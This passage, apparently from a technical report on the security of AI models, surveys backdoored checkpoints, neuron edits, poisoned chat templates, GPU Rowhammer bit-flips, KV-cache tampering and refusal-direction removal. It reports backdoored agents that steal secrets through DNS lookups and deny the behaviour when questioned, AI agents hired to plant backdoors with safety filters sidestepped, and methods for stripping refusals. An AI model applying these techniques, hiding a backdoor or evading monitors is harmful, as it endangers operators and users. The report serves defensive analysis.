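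Many popular copies of models come from individuals. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Some have been downloaded millions of times. Their weights differ from the originals by design, so a user who compares the two will find differences whether or not the uploader also added a backdoor.

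An honest publisher can also lose control of an account. An intruder with the password could replace a trusted file and keep its name, and an operator whose software always fetches the newest version would install the replacement without anyone deciding to. An attacker could also break into the hub itself. *Lazare, veni foras* recounts how OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems during internal security tests in July 2026.

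With a closed model, the main concern is an employee of the provider who has write access to the weights. This insider could use the same edit as a malicious uploader, but it would reach every customer at once, and the customers could not inspect the weights.

### Safe to load, malicious to run

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so loading a model can give an attacker control of the machine. JFrog reported malicious pickle files on public hubs in 2024. Hubs now scan for them, and many publishers have moved to safetensors, a format that stores only numbers.

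Haryati and Zychlinski argue that many operators drew the wrong conclusion from this change. A safetensors file cannot run code when it loads, but its weights still determine what the model writes, and an agent's harness executes some of what the model writes. A malware scanner looks for hostile code, and a backdoored checkpoint doesn't contain any.

An operator can block most load-time malware with little effort by refusing pickle files and scanning downloads, but neither step protects against a backdoor in the weights. However, such a backdoor can only produce text, so it does little harm until that text reaches a person who trusts it or software that acts on it. Load-time malware, by contrast, runs with the privileges of whatever program opens the file, even if nobody ever sends the model a message.

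### Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can plant a backdoor in it. The attacker trains it on some examples that pair the trigger with a malicious response, and on others that pair input without the trigger with a normal response. The model learns to tell the two kinds apart through ordinary training.

LoRA adapters make this cheap. Fine-tuning normally adjusts every number in each of the model's weight matrices. An adapter leaves a matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

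W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The adapter has r(m + n) numbers to learn instead of mn. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 32, that is:

32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144, compared with 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

The adapter is about 1.6% the size of the matrix it modifies. An attacker can publish it as a separate file, or add its update BA to the original matrix W and publish a complete checkpoint, in which case the buyer won't see that an adapter was used.

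The trigger can be a particular kind of input rather than a strange word. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes five open-weight models that the company trained to repair vulnerable code. The models repair ordinary projects correctly, but when the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they also insert an extra line. In this demonstration, the line only writes a harmless message to a log. The training data included other projects in the same programming language and other operating-system kernels, so that the models would react to Linux alone. All of their outputs on Linux kernel code contained the extra line. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

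A buyer who searched the model's inputs for suspicious words would find nothing, because the trigger is the subject of the work, kernel code. Almost no general coding test would activate the backdoor, but work at a company that maintains kernel code would activate it every day.

The JFrog trojan uses an even more general condition: it activates on evidence that the model has a command line. Haryati and Zychlinski varied the system prompts in their training data, and left some out, so that no particular wording could become the trigger.

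They then tested whether an operator could switch the behaviour off by instruction. They wrote four system prompts that forbade it and tried each with the five tool formats used in training, and the model stole the secret in all 20 trials. This does not establish a rate of 100%, since a model that stole the secret 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so in all 20 trials (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). But an operator would be no safer in practice with a rate of 86%. In a further ten trials they questioned the model directly about the behaviour, and the model never revealed it. That is weaker evidence, since a model that revealed the behaviour a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of not revealing it in any of the ten trials (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

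Sending the stolen data out through domain-name lookups also makes the attack more realistic. Operators often put an agent's tools in a sandbox that blocks ordinary internet traffic, but software inside it usually still has to look up names, and those lookups can pass through a chain of servers to one that the attacker runs. The theft succeeded from a container whose only network service was name lookup. Haryati and Zychlinski cite two security companies that found the same gap in commercial products. Check Point found it in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, and Unit 42 found it in a similar service from Amazon.

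The attack needs an accessible secret, a harness that executes the first command without human approval, and a network that lets the lookups leave the organisation. If any of these is missing, the attack fails silently and the model keeps behaving like a normal assistant.

Other groups have built similar agents with different triggers. Haryati and Zychlinski describe one by Pallakonda and colleagues that behaves correctly until the computer's clock reaches a chosen year, then adds a credential-stealing call to at least 99.6% of requests. Ordinary testing before that year would not find the backdoor, but a tester who set the clock forward could. Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a coding agent from the company ProjectDiscovery that downloads and runs an attacker's script after a trigger phrase. Training it cost less than $50, and the company reported that the backdoor activated every time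 the phrase appeared and never without it. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint could compromise coding agents in general, with possible effects including remote code execution.

Poisoning a model this cheaply no longer takes a research team. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reported that one security researcher had poisoned a model in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear. As a harmless test, she first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The flaw also appeared in subject areas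 that the examples had not covered, and she found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

Paxton-Fear used ten examples, far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, but the two experiments measured different things. Her model regularly wrote flawed code, so a buyer who reviewed a sample might well notice the flaw. A model with a backdoor in the strict sense must also behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, which takes more training. The accounts of her experiment give no success rate, so it is better evidence of what such an attack costs than of how reliably it works.

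Antipov also describes a stealthier model by David Kaplan of the security company Origin. When the conversation turns to drug development, the model quietly sends the user's data out through an email tool. A pharmaceutical company would trigger this just by using the model for its work.

### Persistence through later training

If an organisation downloads a model with a backdoor, training it further may not remove the backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the next. They then applied the standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well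 to them.

The backdoor survived all of these methods. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise the true trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the developers' prompts, which made them look safer, but still misbehaved on the trigger.

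That result is nearly three years old, but the poisoned agents in the studies by Hu and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues also kept their backdoors after training on clean data. An attacker who owns the checkpoint can also fine-tune it on typical customer data, check whether the backdoor still works, and publish only a version that passes.

Further training can even expose the training data to the attacker. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 work by Feng and Tramèr showing that a corrupted base model can capture the private data a downstream user fine-tunes it on. An organisation that fine-tunes an unfamiliar checkpoint on confidential records therefore puts those records at risk, and also inherits whatever behaviour the checkpoint already has.

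### Editing a few neurons

An attacker can also skip most of the training and edit specific weights directly. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, so that it stated one particular falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed normal.

Making an agent run a planted command is harder than making a chatbot repeat a falsehood. The agent's harness runs only commands in an exact format, so a command with one wrong token may do nothing. According to *Lazare, veni foras*, earlier editing methods lose this exactness as the planted text gets longer. The paper's method, Lazarus, avoids this by assigning roughly one neuron to each token of the command.

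A neuron here is one term in a sum. Each layer of a modern language model contains a feed-forward block, which takes in h, the list of numbers for the current token, and computes:

MLP(h) = Σₙ aₙ(h) dₙ

aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h)

silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Neuron n has three lists of weights. The gate weights gₙ and the weights uₙ together determine how active the neuron is, measured by a single number aₙ(h). The output weights dₙ determine what the neuron adds to the block's result when it is active. The function silu barely changes large positive inputs but maps large negative ones to nearly zero. For example, silu(10) is almost exactly 10, while silu(−10) is about −0.0005. So a neuron whose gate score gₙ · h is strongly negative contributes almost nothing, whatever its output weights are.

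Some neurons are almost inactive on nearly all ordinary text. Removing one barely changes the model's predictions, so an attacker can repurpose it without harming the model's normal behavior. The block is a sum, so rewriting one neuron's term leaves the others unchanged. The attacker sets the gate weights so that the gate score is positive only when the trigger appears somewhere in the context. This is possible because h already carries information from earlier tokens. The output weights then raise the score of one chosen token.

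Lazarus edits the last feed-forward block, whose output goes almost directly into the logits, so even a moderate change there has a very large effect. At a temperature of 1, raising one token's logit by 10 multiplies its probability relative to each other token by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Once the model has written the first token of the command, the next neuron becomes active and raises the second token's logit, and so on until the command is complete.

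A command that fetches a longer script from the attacker's server needs only a few tokens. Hu and colleagues used this technique when they poisoned pretraining data.

The attacker needs no control over the victim's software or prompts. To fit the edit, the attacker runs the model on recorded agent sessions, with and without the trigger, and then makes a few hundred small adjustments to the edited neurons alone. The table shows the share of triggered test sessions in which the model produced the command.

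| Model | Edited neurons | Recorded sessions used for fitting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The edited block of the Nemotron model has more than 12,000 neurons. If each list of weights holds about 4,000 numbers, which is typical for a model of this size, then rewriting all three lists for seven neurons changes:

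7 × 3 × 4,000 = 84,000 weights

That is about one weight in every 100,000. Neither model produced the command in any of the test sessions that lacked the trigger.

*Lazare, veni foras* also measures how far the edit disturbs ordinary predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original model assigns to token i, and qᵢ is the probability that the edited model assigns to it. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the Qwen model, D averaged less than 0.003. For comparison, if there are only two possible next tokens, lowering the likelier one from 90% to 88% gives a divergence of 0.002. The edited Qwen model also scored close to the original on a mathematics benchmark and a standard set of terminal tasks, so those tests would give a buyer no reason to reject it.

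The table's figures for Qwen3.6-27B don't support the claim in the paper's summary that it and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, are "equally vulnerable". With the same 23 sessions, the attack worked about half as often on Qwen as on the smaller Nemotron model, and the rate on Qwen stayed lower even with a hundred times as many sessions. Two models from different families are too few to show that size is the reason. A 51% success rate would still be enough for many purposes. If an agent met the trigger four times, with an independent 51% chance of running the command each time, the probability that the command would run at least once is 1 − 0.49⁴, or about 94%.

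Transfer between harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent, is a bigger obstacle. Harnesses expect commands in different formats, and an edit makes the model write one fixed sequence of tokens. When the team tested a single edit in a format not used during fitting, the model produced the exact action 40% of the time. An insider would already know which harness the model will run in, but someone who uploads a model for strangers has to guess. Guessing a popular harness would cover many of those users.

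The trigger can be in the user's request or appear later in text the agent reads, such as a machine's name in the output of a command. A trigger that appears later lets an attacker target a particular system instead of a particular person. For example, an agent could work normally on test machines and misbehave when it reaches a production server whose name the attacker knew in advance.

In February 2026, an AI system, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea, which is that someone could edit silent neurons one at a time and chain them together. Microsoft's researchers shared the finding with security teams inside and outside the company and spent the following months developing and testing it. The edits leave traces, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can find them.

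### Asking an AI agent to plant the backdoor

By November 2026 an attacker no longer had to understand the method. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial AI agents, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, a written objective and let them work out how to backdoor a model by editing its weights. Their targets were five open-weight vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, with 500 million to 4 billion weights each.

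Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, so it could not look up published attacks. The rules forbade training and automated search. The agent could inspect the model, run it on a small set of images and change its weights. It could submit each attempt to a separate program, which returned only overall scores on images the agent never saw. The agent also had to design the trigger, a pattern that could change each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255.

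A person would struggle to see a change that small. Engineers measure the similarity of two images by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared difference between them. If every pixel moves by the full 4 levels, the ratio is:

−10 log₁₀((4/255)²) ≈ 36.1 decibels

The measured values were about 36 decibels, so the agents had used almost the whole allowance.

Three of the models were content moderators, which judge whether an image is safe to publish. Adding the pattern made them pass 93% to 100% of the images they otherwise rejected. The other two models read text in images, and the pattern made them output text the attacker chose 78% to 100% of the time. The edits hardly changed accuracy on images without the pattern. One moderator, ShieldGemma 2, scored 67% on a standard test before the edits and 67% or 68% after them.

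The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of a model's weights, which would be 1,500 weights in the smallest model and 12,000 in the largest. Each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees. Many of the agents' solutions took over inactive or weakly active neurons, as Lazarus does, even though the agents had no access to that work. This suggests that any person or system able to examine a model's weights could easily find the weakness.

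The agents' safeguards did little to stop this. Dabholkar and colleagues told the agents that the task was harmless weight editing, and a safety filter halted one of the six runs against the content moderators. An attacker who was refused could switch to another agent, as the researchers had already done with the same target.

These models were small, and a moderator with a few billion weights is much simpler than a frontier agent. But companies do use models of this size to screen images, because they have so many to process. The larger practical doubt is whether the trigger would survive being uploaded. Many websites resize and recompress uploaded images, which might destroy such a faint pattern, so an attacker would want to know how the site processes images as well as which model it runs.

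### Chat templates and hardware-dependent backdoors

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the weights by altering the model's chat template, as Fogel and colleagues did. The altered template puts hidden instructions at the very top of the prompt, ahead of the operator's system prompt, where instructions influence models most. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a file that can run to hundreds. In some tests the hidden instructions were to include the attacker's web address in the answer, and the model did so more than 80% of the time. In 3,868 runs of simulated agent tasks, the altered templates also redirected agents' use of tools, and none of the prompt-injection defences that came with the tests stopped them. Those defences examine text from users and tools, but the template adds its instructions afterwards.

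A template attack works because a model follows instructions, so training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make the attack more effective. A template is also much easier to inspect than an edit to the weights, because it is readable text. The 1.8 million files that Fogel and colleagues counted on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. An operator can compare a downloaded template with the original developer's in a few minutes, but can't compare a quantized copy's weights as simply, because quantization changes nearly all of them.

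An attacker can also make a backdoor depend on the hardware that runs the model. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the final result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different graphics processors add up long sums in different orders, so the same model and input produce very slightly different results, which normally go unnoticed. But an attacker who controls the weights can make two answers almost tied on a chosen input, so that rounding determines which one the model gives. The model then gives the harmless answer on the tester's hardware and the harmful one on the hardware used in production.

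This attack is fragile because the attacker has to know which processor the victim uses, and a software update that changes the order of the sums could disable the backdoor or expose it. A similar attack that uses quantization is more robust. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. The person who quantizes and republishes such a model may be honest, and anyone who tests only the full-precision original will miss the backdoor. The sensible precaution against both attacks is to test the exact file that will go into service, on the hardware that will run it.

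### What an attacker still needs

Planting a backdoor now takes an afternoon and costs less than $100, so the cost of building one is a poor guide to how likely an attack is. The attacker still needs someone to use the backdoored model, something to set off the trigger, and the model to have permissions worth abusing.

Adoption is the hardest of these to estimate, because researchers cannot responsibly publish a working trojan and count its victims. Download figures for modified models show that people readily install files from strangers, but a new upload might attract little attention among the hundreds of thousands already there. Dabholkar and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use a name that resembles a popular model's, a trick that already works with software packages. Stealing a publisher's account would work better, because the account already has an audience.

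Uploading a backdoored model is a poor way to target one particular organisation unless the attacker knows what that organisation usually downloads. An insider, or an intruder who can already write to the organisation's storage, can replace the exact file in use. But someone with that much access can often steal data more directly, and would need a reason to prefer a backdoor, such as keeping a way back in after the organisation has found the original intrusion.

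The demonstrations differ most in who supplies the trigger.

| Backdoor | What sets it off | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The trojan of Haryati and Zychlinski | A command line on the first turn | The operator, by deploying the model as an agent |
| AISLE's code repairer | Code from the Linux kernel | Anyone who uses the model on that project |
| The dated agent of Pallakonda and colleagues | The clock reaching a chosen year | Nobody; it happens by itself |
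| Lazarus | A chosen string in a request or a tool's output | The victim's normal work, or an attacker who can place text where the agent will read it |
| The image moderators of Dabholkar and colleagues | A faint pattern in a picture | The attacker, by uploading a picture |
| The templates of Fogel and colleagues | A phrase in the user's message | A user who happens to type it |

A broad trigger reaches more victims but gets caught sooner. The JFrog trojan acts in the first turn of every conversation where the model has access to a command line, so one customer who records name lookups could expose it for everyone. A narrow trigger can stay hidden for years but may never occur. The image-moderation models avoid this trade-off because the attacker can upload a marked picture at any time, and others are unlikely to produce the pattern by accident. Any model that screens material from the public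 has the same weakness, so a moderation model's origin matters more than its small size suggests.

The harm from a backdoor depends heavily on the model's permissions. The seven-neuron edit would make a chatbot without tools print one odd line of text. *Lazare, veni foras* compares the same edit in an agent that can run commands and reach cloud credentials to giving the attacker a remote login as the user. The two popular open-source agent frameworks it examines give agents these permissions by default.

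## Tampering with a model's memory while it runs

A serving program copies the weights from the checkpoint into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and computes every answer from that copy. To change the copy, an attacker must control the serving machine or run their own program on the same hardware. Sending prompts doesn't give an attacker this access unless a flaw in the surrounding software lets a prompt run code.

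### Intruders in the serving software

The weights are ordinary data to the serving program, so an intruder who can run code with that program's privileges can overwrite any of them without changing the file on disk or its checksum. Reloading the clean file undoes the change, but the intruder still has access.

Such an intruder can make very large edits. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing method for removing a model's refusals that alters 0.7 billion to 23.4 billion weights, depending on the model. Backdoors that alter only a few neurons, which others have planted in checkpoints, would be even easier to insert.

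This attack is about as likely as an ordinary server break-in, and the same precautions apply. As with a backdoored checkpoint, an intruder with this much access can usually steal data more directly, so most would probably tamper with the weights only if they wanted to influence the model's answers without anyone noticing.

### How hammering flips a bit

Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory that they have no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip restores all the charges many times a second, but a program that opens one row often enough between restores can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, which may hold another user's data.

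Researchers have known of the problem in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation model. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of a row within 23 milliseconds. The memory has a defence that detects busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number, and the team overloaded it with decoys. Hammering each of four memory banks for 30 hours flipped eight bits in total. The same effort flipped none on an A100, a data-centre card, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

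### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Eight bits are a tiny part of a 48-gigabyte card, but the effect of a flip depends on where it lands. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 15)

Take a weight of −0.109375, which is −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. Its stored exponent is 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11011, which is 27:

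before: −1.75 × 2^(11 − 15) = −0.109375

after: −1.75 × 2^(27 − 15) = −7,168

The weight is now 65,536 times larger. Flipping a bit in the fraction instead might change the original weight to −0.1172, which would hardly matter. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, and nearly all of a model's weights fall in that range, so an attacker wants a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 in that position. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip would produce about −3.7 × 10³⁷, which seems more likely to wreck the output than to change it subtly.

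Two of the eight flips in *GPUHammer* met this condition. With either one, the team cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71% to less than 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. The team produced the flips on real hardware, but the accuracy after the flip is the lowest of 50 attempts per model, each hitting a different weight. Two other flips, which changed a weight's fraction bits, had almost no effect.

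### Removing a model's refusals

Coalson and colleagues tried to make a chat model answer harmful requests while otherwise working normally, which an operator would find harder to notice than a classifier that had started guessing. They first simulated the bit flips in ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Flipping between 5 and 25 bits produced harmful answers to 80–98% of 159 test requests and lowered general benchmark scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The larger models were no safer than the small ones.

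The search chooses bits to flip one at a time, keeping earlier flips in place, because two flips that each help the attack alone may not help together. Finding 25 bits in a 7-billion-weight model took about nine days on one GPU, but an attacker can do this in advance on a private copy of the model.

The simulation let the attacker flip any bit, but on a real A6000 the team found only ten that would flip. The attack used the two that turned a 0 into a 1 in the highest exponent position. The team made the system repeatedly move the model out of GPU memory and back, which let them place a different weight over the same weak cell each time. They altered 19 to 25 weights in each of five models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The models then gave harmful answers to 69–91% of the requests, and their benchmark scores fell by 3.3 points on average.

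Keeping the weights private helps only partly if the model derives from a public one. In simulation, flipping bits chosen on one version of a model succeeded on 70% of requests when the target differed only in its last stage of training. The rate was 49% when the two models shared little more than their architecture and pretraining, and below 20% when they had less in common.

Tampering with the memory of a live service makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to embarrass its operator or harm its other users. Someone who only wants answers that the service refuses to give can download one of the thousands of models that others have already modified not to refuse.

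### From flipped bits to the whole machine

Newer attacks target page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program can access. These tables are also stored in GPU memory, and flipping a bit in the right entry can let a program change its own permissions.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with real bit flips on an A6000. They found 34 flips in six banks, nine of them suitable, which meant about three hours of preparation for each suitable flip. The takeover then took less than 20 seconds and gave their program access to all of the GPU's memory. They copied a language model's weights out of a running server. They also reduced five image models to chance accuracy by changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which an operator could not have detected by checking the models' weights.

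From there they gained root, or full administrator control, on the host computer. An attacker with root has the same freedom as someone who broke in through the serving software, and is no longer limited to changing a few dozen bits.

Two other 2026 attacks, *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and GeForge, also reach the host's memory. Both work only if the host's IOMMU, which restricts the memory a device can reach, is off. It is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* works with the IOMMU on, because it exploits flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

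### When error correction fails

Error-correcting code (ECC) stops all of the attacks above. The card stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair any single flipped bit, or detect any two, within the same 16 bytes. Three flips can look like one, which causes the card to change the wrong bit.

Earlier attacks caused too few bit flips for two or three to land together. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer the target rows harder than the decoys. With ECC off, they got 377,000 flips per gigabyte on an A5000 and about 114,000 on an A6000, where *GPUHammer* had got 16. The time to gain root on an unprotected A6000 fell from almost 22 hours to about a minute.

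The researchers then turned ECC on and hammered four banks of the A6000, which produced 94 uncorrectable double errors, about one an hour. Each crashed the card, but programs could use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the crash, long enough to gain root if the IOMMU was off. They also found one triple error, which caused no crash and gave them root even with the IOMMU on. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

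Some coverage overstated this result. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported root access with ECC enabled on four models of card, but the team tested ECC only on the A6000. The other three were rented, and the cloud provider didn't let customers turn ECC on. The version that defeats both ECC and the IOMMU relied on one triple error on one card. This shows that the two defences together can fail, but it is little evidence of how often they would.

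The same hammering produced no bit flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. Their memory may be less vulnerable, or it may need a different hammering pattern.

### The key-value cache

Memory also holds the model's intermediate results. For every token it has processed, a model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, a key and a value, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. Someone who alters this key-value cache changes the context the model uses for the rest of its answer, without changing the prompt or the weights.

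Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced part of the cache mid-answer with cache data computed from a different topic, in 324 configurations of Qwen 3 models. This could pull the answer towards the other topic. Rowhammer's scattered bit flips could not replace a whole section of cache, so a real attacker would need write access to GPU memory. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) reports that controlled corruption of the cache in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma models caused failures in tasks such as summarising and answering questions from documents. Lightweight defences helped only partly.

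A smaller change may be enough. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes how to redirect a model's output with one temporary flip in the values stored for the last input token. It makes the big assumption that the attacker can cause that flip, which has to hit the right place in data that may exist only briefly.

Shared cache is an easier target. Serving software often keeps one copy of the cache for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt, so the data stays in memory longer and a single flip can affect many users. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions of a bfloat16 number, all but the three highest exponent bits, made the output collapse less than 1% of the time. An operator would be less likely to notice a flip that leaves the output readable.

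*BlockJack* (2026) considers a different target, the table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. A fault in that table could make one customer's request read another's context, which could disclose that context or alter the response.

### How often a deployment meets the conditions

| Condition | Closed model behind an interface | Rented GPU | In-house machine |
|---|---|---|---|
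| The attacker's program runs on the same card | Only from inside the provider's systems | Yes if customers share the card; otherwise only through malicious software the renter installs | Colleagues on a shared machine, or malicious software |
| The memory is susceptible | Probably not, as large models mostly run on data-centre cards | Yes on an RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 | The same four cards, which are common in workstations |
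| Error correction is off or defeated | The customer can't tell | Sometimes off by default, and the renter may be unable to change it | The operator decides |
| The attacker can work out the memory layout | Only from inside | Yes, by timing memory accesses | The same |

The first two conditions rule out most large deployments. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs 140 gigabytes, almost three times the memory of an A6000, so operators usually run such models on data-centre cards with a different type of memory called HBM. Neither *GPUHammer* nor *GPUThor* produced bit flips in HBM. The susceptible cards suit models of up to about 20 billion weights, or larger ones in compressed form. Models served from a computer's main memory are also exposed, and *TFL* (2026) cites work that reliably flipped bits in DDR5, the current generation of that memory.

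Customers share a GPU less often than they rent a whole one, but Google's Kubernetes service, for example, lets several customers' programs take turns on the same GPU. Attacks on another customer's weights also depend on how the software allocates memory. Both *GPUHammer* and *PrisonBreak* assumed an allocator that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker choose where the victim's weights would go. NVIDIA's default allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and the researchers left that case to future work. The page-table attacks don't require the victim's weights to be at a particular location.

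The last barrier is often missing. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Most organisations are unlikely to face a Rowhammer attack. The risk deserves attention where people who don't trust each other share one of the four susceptible cards, for example on a university cluster or a cheap cloud service.

### Vendors' advice and what it costs

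NVIDIA first told customers to turn on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported at the time that nobody was exploiting the flaw. After *GPUThor*, NVIDIA advised combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, relayed this advice to its members and warned that a driver update would not fully fix the problem.

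In the *GPUHammer* tests, ECC slowed machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. It also uses about 6% of the card's memory, or 3 of an A6000's 48 gigabytes. These losses are modest, given that ECC stops every published attack but one and makes that one take days instead of a minute. Monitoring takes little effort, because hammering produces a burst of corrected errors. However, the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator has to watch for the rise as it happens.

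Giving each customer a whole card stops an attacker from taking turns with a victim on the same GPU, but it undercuts the business of selling GPU time in small pieces. NVIDIA also offers ways to divide a card so that customers' data never share a memory bank. This blocks the direct attack on weights, though Lin and colleagues list its effect on their page-table attack as unknown. A lasting fix needs memory with stronger error correction or better tracking of frequently accessed rows, which operators can get only by buying new hardware.

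## Attacks on a model's internal representations

An intruder who can write to a serving machine's memory can change the model's activations as well as its weights. Most attackers can't reach that memory and can only try to influence the activations through the text they send. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the attacker can change activations, read them, or only send text. Reading activations is mainly a privacy risk, because they can reveal the text that produced them, but it also helps an attacker plan changes to them.

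### How a behaviour becomes a direction

At each layer, the list of numbers that represents a token can be treated as a point in space. A list of two numbers would be a point on a flat page. Llama-4-Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, uses 5,120 numbers per token. Moving the point in certain directions changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

To find the direction for refusal, a researcher runs the model on harmful requests that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers, then subtracts the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used just 128 prompts in each set. Suppose the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8).

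Now take a new harmful request with activations h = (5, 5). The product h · r measures how far h extends in the refusal direction:

h · r = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7

Projection removes that part and leaves the rest:

h′ = h − (h · r) r = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new point has no component along r, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, removing that component leaves the other 5,119 unchanged, which helps explain why a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities. Steering can also add a multiple of r to make the model more likely to refuse, or subtract one to make it less likely.

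In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) recounts that adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Someone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no layer writes anything along that direction. Many of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face were made this way.

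### One direction or several

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that would reliably switch refusal on and off in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough and extra ones added little, but several different directions worked about equally well.

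But when they instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, removing as many as five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. It had little effect on the Llama model and made the Qwen model's answers incoherent. An operator's instruction to decline certain topics might therefore still work after the safety direction is removed, though the team did not test instructions that narrow.

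Cheng and colleagues help explain why different directions can have the same effect. They compared steering vectors produced by three methods, and some pairs had a cosine similarity as low as 0.10, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the vectors acted through largely the same connections inside the model. Steering mostly changed the information that attention carries between tokens. It depended much less on which tokens the model attended to, and holding all the attention scores at their normal values weakened the effect by only about 9%. A monitor that tracked only attention scores would probably miss this kind of tampering.

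### Open weights and the people harmed

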